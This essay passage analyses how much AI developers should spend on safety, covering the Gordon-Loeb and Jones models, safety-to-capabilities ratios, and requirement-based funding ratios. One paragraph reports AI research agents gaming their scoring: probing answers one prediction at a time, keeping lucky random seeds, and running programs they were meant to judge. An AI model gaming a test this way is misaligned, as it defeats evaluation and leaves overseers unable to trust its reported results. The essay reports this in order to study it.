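The 37% is an upper limit, and the best amount is often much lower. With β = 1 in the first class, the best spending is (√u − 1)/u of the expected loss, where u = αvL, and a fraction 1/√u of that loss remains.

| u | Best spending, share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
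|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 25 | 16% | 20% |
| 100 | 9% | 10% |

For a given expected loss, a higher u means the same security spending prevents more loss. As u rises from 4 to 100, optimal spending falls by almost two-thirds and the remaining loss falls by four-fifths. So even when a firm spends the optimal amount and the denominator is expected loss, a lower ratio can go with less risk.

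In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples of the second class, with L at $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, protection costs more than the expected loss it prevents, so the firm does best to spend nothing on its most exposed information. An AI developer in that position could decline to run the system at all, but the model doesn't include that option.

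The model also includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a developer's systems would cause $10 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $500 million. The ceiling would be $184 million based on the developer's losses and $3.7 billion based on total losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a firm cares only about the average outcome, which is unrealistic when the worst outcome could be ruinous. The most serious AI risks therefore fall outside their model.

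The ceiling doesn't always hold, even for ordinary losses. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers a threat that a firm can eliminate by spending b, with S = v(1 − z/b)^k. Optimal spending can then reach ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss, which approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. Without a technical condition on the function's smoothness, k can fall towards 1 and the figure approaches 100%. Willemson also sees no reason to assume that either of the original classes describes a real threat.

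Attackers can respond as well. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. This model seems to better describe a rival trying to steal an AI model's weights. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model to include attacks that arrive in bursts.

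### Jones's share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses a much larger denominator because he is interested in the harm to everyone. He starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

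In his model, a single risk of human extinction arrives after ten years, and people can spend part of their income beforehand to reduce it. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The calculation gives no weight to future generations unless otherwise stated.

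| Scenario | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count as much as one extra population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than the baseline when money does little to reduce risk, because less of it is worth spending. It is also lower when money reduces risk effectively, because people need less of it. As in Gordon and Loeb's model, you can't tell from the percentage alone whether a problem is hopeless or nearly solved.

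Jones also ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

The model also seems to undercount costs. Its equations appear to use ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending to calculate what people give up. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and in the baseline this lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the lives at stake at about 120 times a year's consumption, which equals GDP in the model, so the reduction is worth about 40% of a year's GDP. The programme would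 therefore cost around four times as much as it gained.

Counting all ten years of cost reduces the best level of spending in the baseline to zero. That level rises above zero once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the best level in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Very high spending could still be right, but the case for it depends much more on the size of the risk than Jones's results suggest.

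Other objections apply to either version. Estimates of the value of a life come largely from small everyday risks, such as accidents at work, and may not apply to the risk of extinction. It's also doubtful that anyone could spend such sums well. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly nine times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and research couldn't absorb that much soon. But spending in the model means any consumption that people give up, so it could include income lost by developing AI more slowly.

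A developer can't turn Jones's percentage of GDP into a percentage of its own budget without first deciding how much of the risk it creates. The two models do lead to the same rule, though. At the best level of spending,

outlay ÷ expected harm that remains = the percentage by which harm falls when outlay rises by 1%

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 and u = 4 should spend $100,000, which leaves an expected loss of $200,000. The ratio of spending to remaining loss is then 0.5, and another 1% of spending would lower the remaining loss by about 0.5%. A firm should spend more if its ratio is below the percentage by which 1% more spending would lower its remaining loss. This is a better test than any share of revenue or compute because it accounts for both the size of the remaining loss and how much spending reduces it. Nobody knows either number for an advanced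 AI system.

### Whether safety keeps pace with capabilities

The ratio of safety to capabilities work, S/C, can be calculated without estimating harm. If capabilities research creates most of the new danger, C is a rough stand-in for how fast the danger is growing. A developer whose S/C falls year after year is probably finding new problems more slowly than it creates them. Unlike a share of revenue, S/C also changes when a company speeds up its research without selling more.

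But equal spending need not produce equal progress. Suppose a dollar of safety research solves *a* units of safety problems and a dollar of capabilities research creates *b* units. Safety keeps pace only if *aS* is at least *bC*, so *S/C* must be at least *b/a*. There is no reason to expect *b/a* to equal one, and it can change. In the earlier staffing example, AI tools helped other researchers more than safety researchers, which would double the *S/C* needed to keep pace. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to test separately how well AI systems automate each kind of research.

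For published research, S/C makes more sense for the whole industry than for one company. If the two developers in the earlier example spend the rest of their budgets on capabilities, the small one has an S/C of 43%, the large one 5.3%, and the two combined 5.9%. The small developer hardly changes the combined figure because the large one does nearly all the capabilities work.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, shows how far cost and output can diverge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgement. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. A method's score is the share of a performance gap that it recovers. The score is 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would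 after training on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, shared code and findings, and used about $18,000 of computing and model access, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents may not have been cheaper than the people. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, which would cost about $18,000 at an assumed $160 an hour, before computing costs. At that rate, the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money. The agents' $18,000 leaves out the time people spent choosing the problem, building the scoring system and closing loopholes in it. People also gave each agent a broad research direction, and agents without one made slower progress.

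The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues checked for such problems by testing two of the methods on new subjects. The best one worked for both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding.

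Both models were also tiny by current standards, which is a more serious limit. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly. Even so, the $18,000 closed most of a gap on a small benchmark and produced no detectable improvement in a real product. The amount of risk it removed is unknown and could so far be zero.

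S/C, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending, can mislead when AI agents make research cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on safety research and $4.7 billion on capabilities research, an S/C of 6.4%. If agents can do the same safety research for $150 million and the developer keeps the savings, S/C halves although the protection is the same. If agents instead double what the capabilities money achieves and do nothing for safety, S/C stays at 6.4% although safety research has fallen behind capabilities research.

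The second possibility may be the greater worry. Anthropic regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a small model's training code, and reports that the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Work like this has a clear score that agents can use to test thousands of changes, but much safety research has no such score.

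Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas and trying them to designing good measures of success. In follow-up work, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on benchmarks for failures such as deception, but acknowledged that success in alignment research is enormously hard to measure. A developer may therefore need to spend more on designing tests as the research itself gets cheaper.

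### The cost of meeting a requirement

Another approach starts with what a developer has to achieve. Whatever percentage of its revenue a manufacturer spends on safety, aviation regulators require a failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours or less.

An AI requirement might be that an outside team with a month to try can't get a model to help make a biological weapon, or that monitors catch at least 99% of the sabotage that testers plant in agents' work. The developer or an independent body estimates the cost of meeting the requirement, and that cost becomes the denominator:

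funding ratio = outlay ÷ estimated cost of meeting the requirement

Suppose the small developer needs $240 million to meet its requirements and the large one needs $4 billion. If they spend $300 million and $2 billion, their funding ratios are 125% and 50%. If the large developer's next model is harder to control and the cost of meeting its requirements rises to $8 billion, its ratio falls to 25%. If someone then invents a method that cuts that cost to $1.6 billion, the ratio rises to 125%. In each case the ratio moves in the same direction as safety, whereas safety spending as a share of revenue or research spending wouldn't.

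The cost estimate is the weak point. A developer that makes its own estimate has a motive to keep it low, and safety projects can run over budget like any others. Some requirements can't be sensibly estimated. For example, nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model has no hidden aims, so doing it could cost a billion dollars, or no amount of money might be enough.

A funding ratio of 50% doesn't mean that the developer has removed half the risk. A company that has secured half of its data centres against theft may have prevented hardly any theft, because a thief will go to the other half. A developer that chooses its own requirements can also reach 100% by choosing easy ones.

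An outside body would therefore have to set the requirements, and testers would have to check the result without considering what the developer spent. They would also need tests the developer hasn't seen, since the agents in Anthropic's experiment found ways to raise their scores that were unrelated to the problem. If two equally dangerous systems pass the same demanding tests, the developer that spent a tenth as much has reduced risk just as much.
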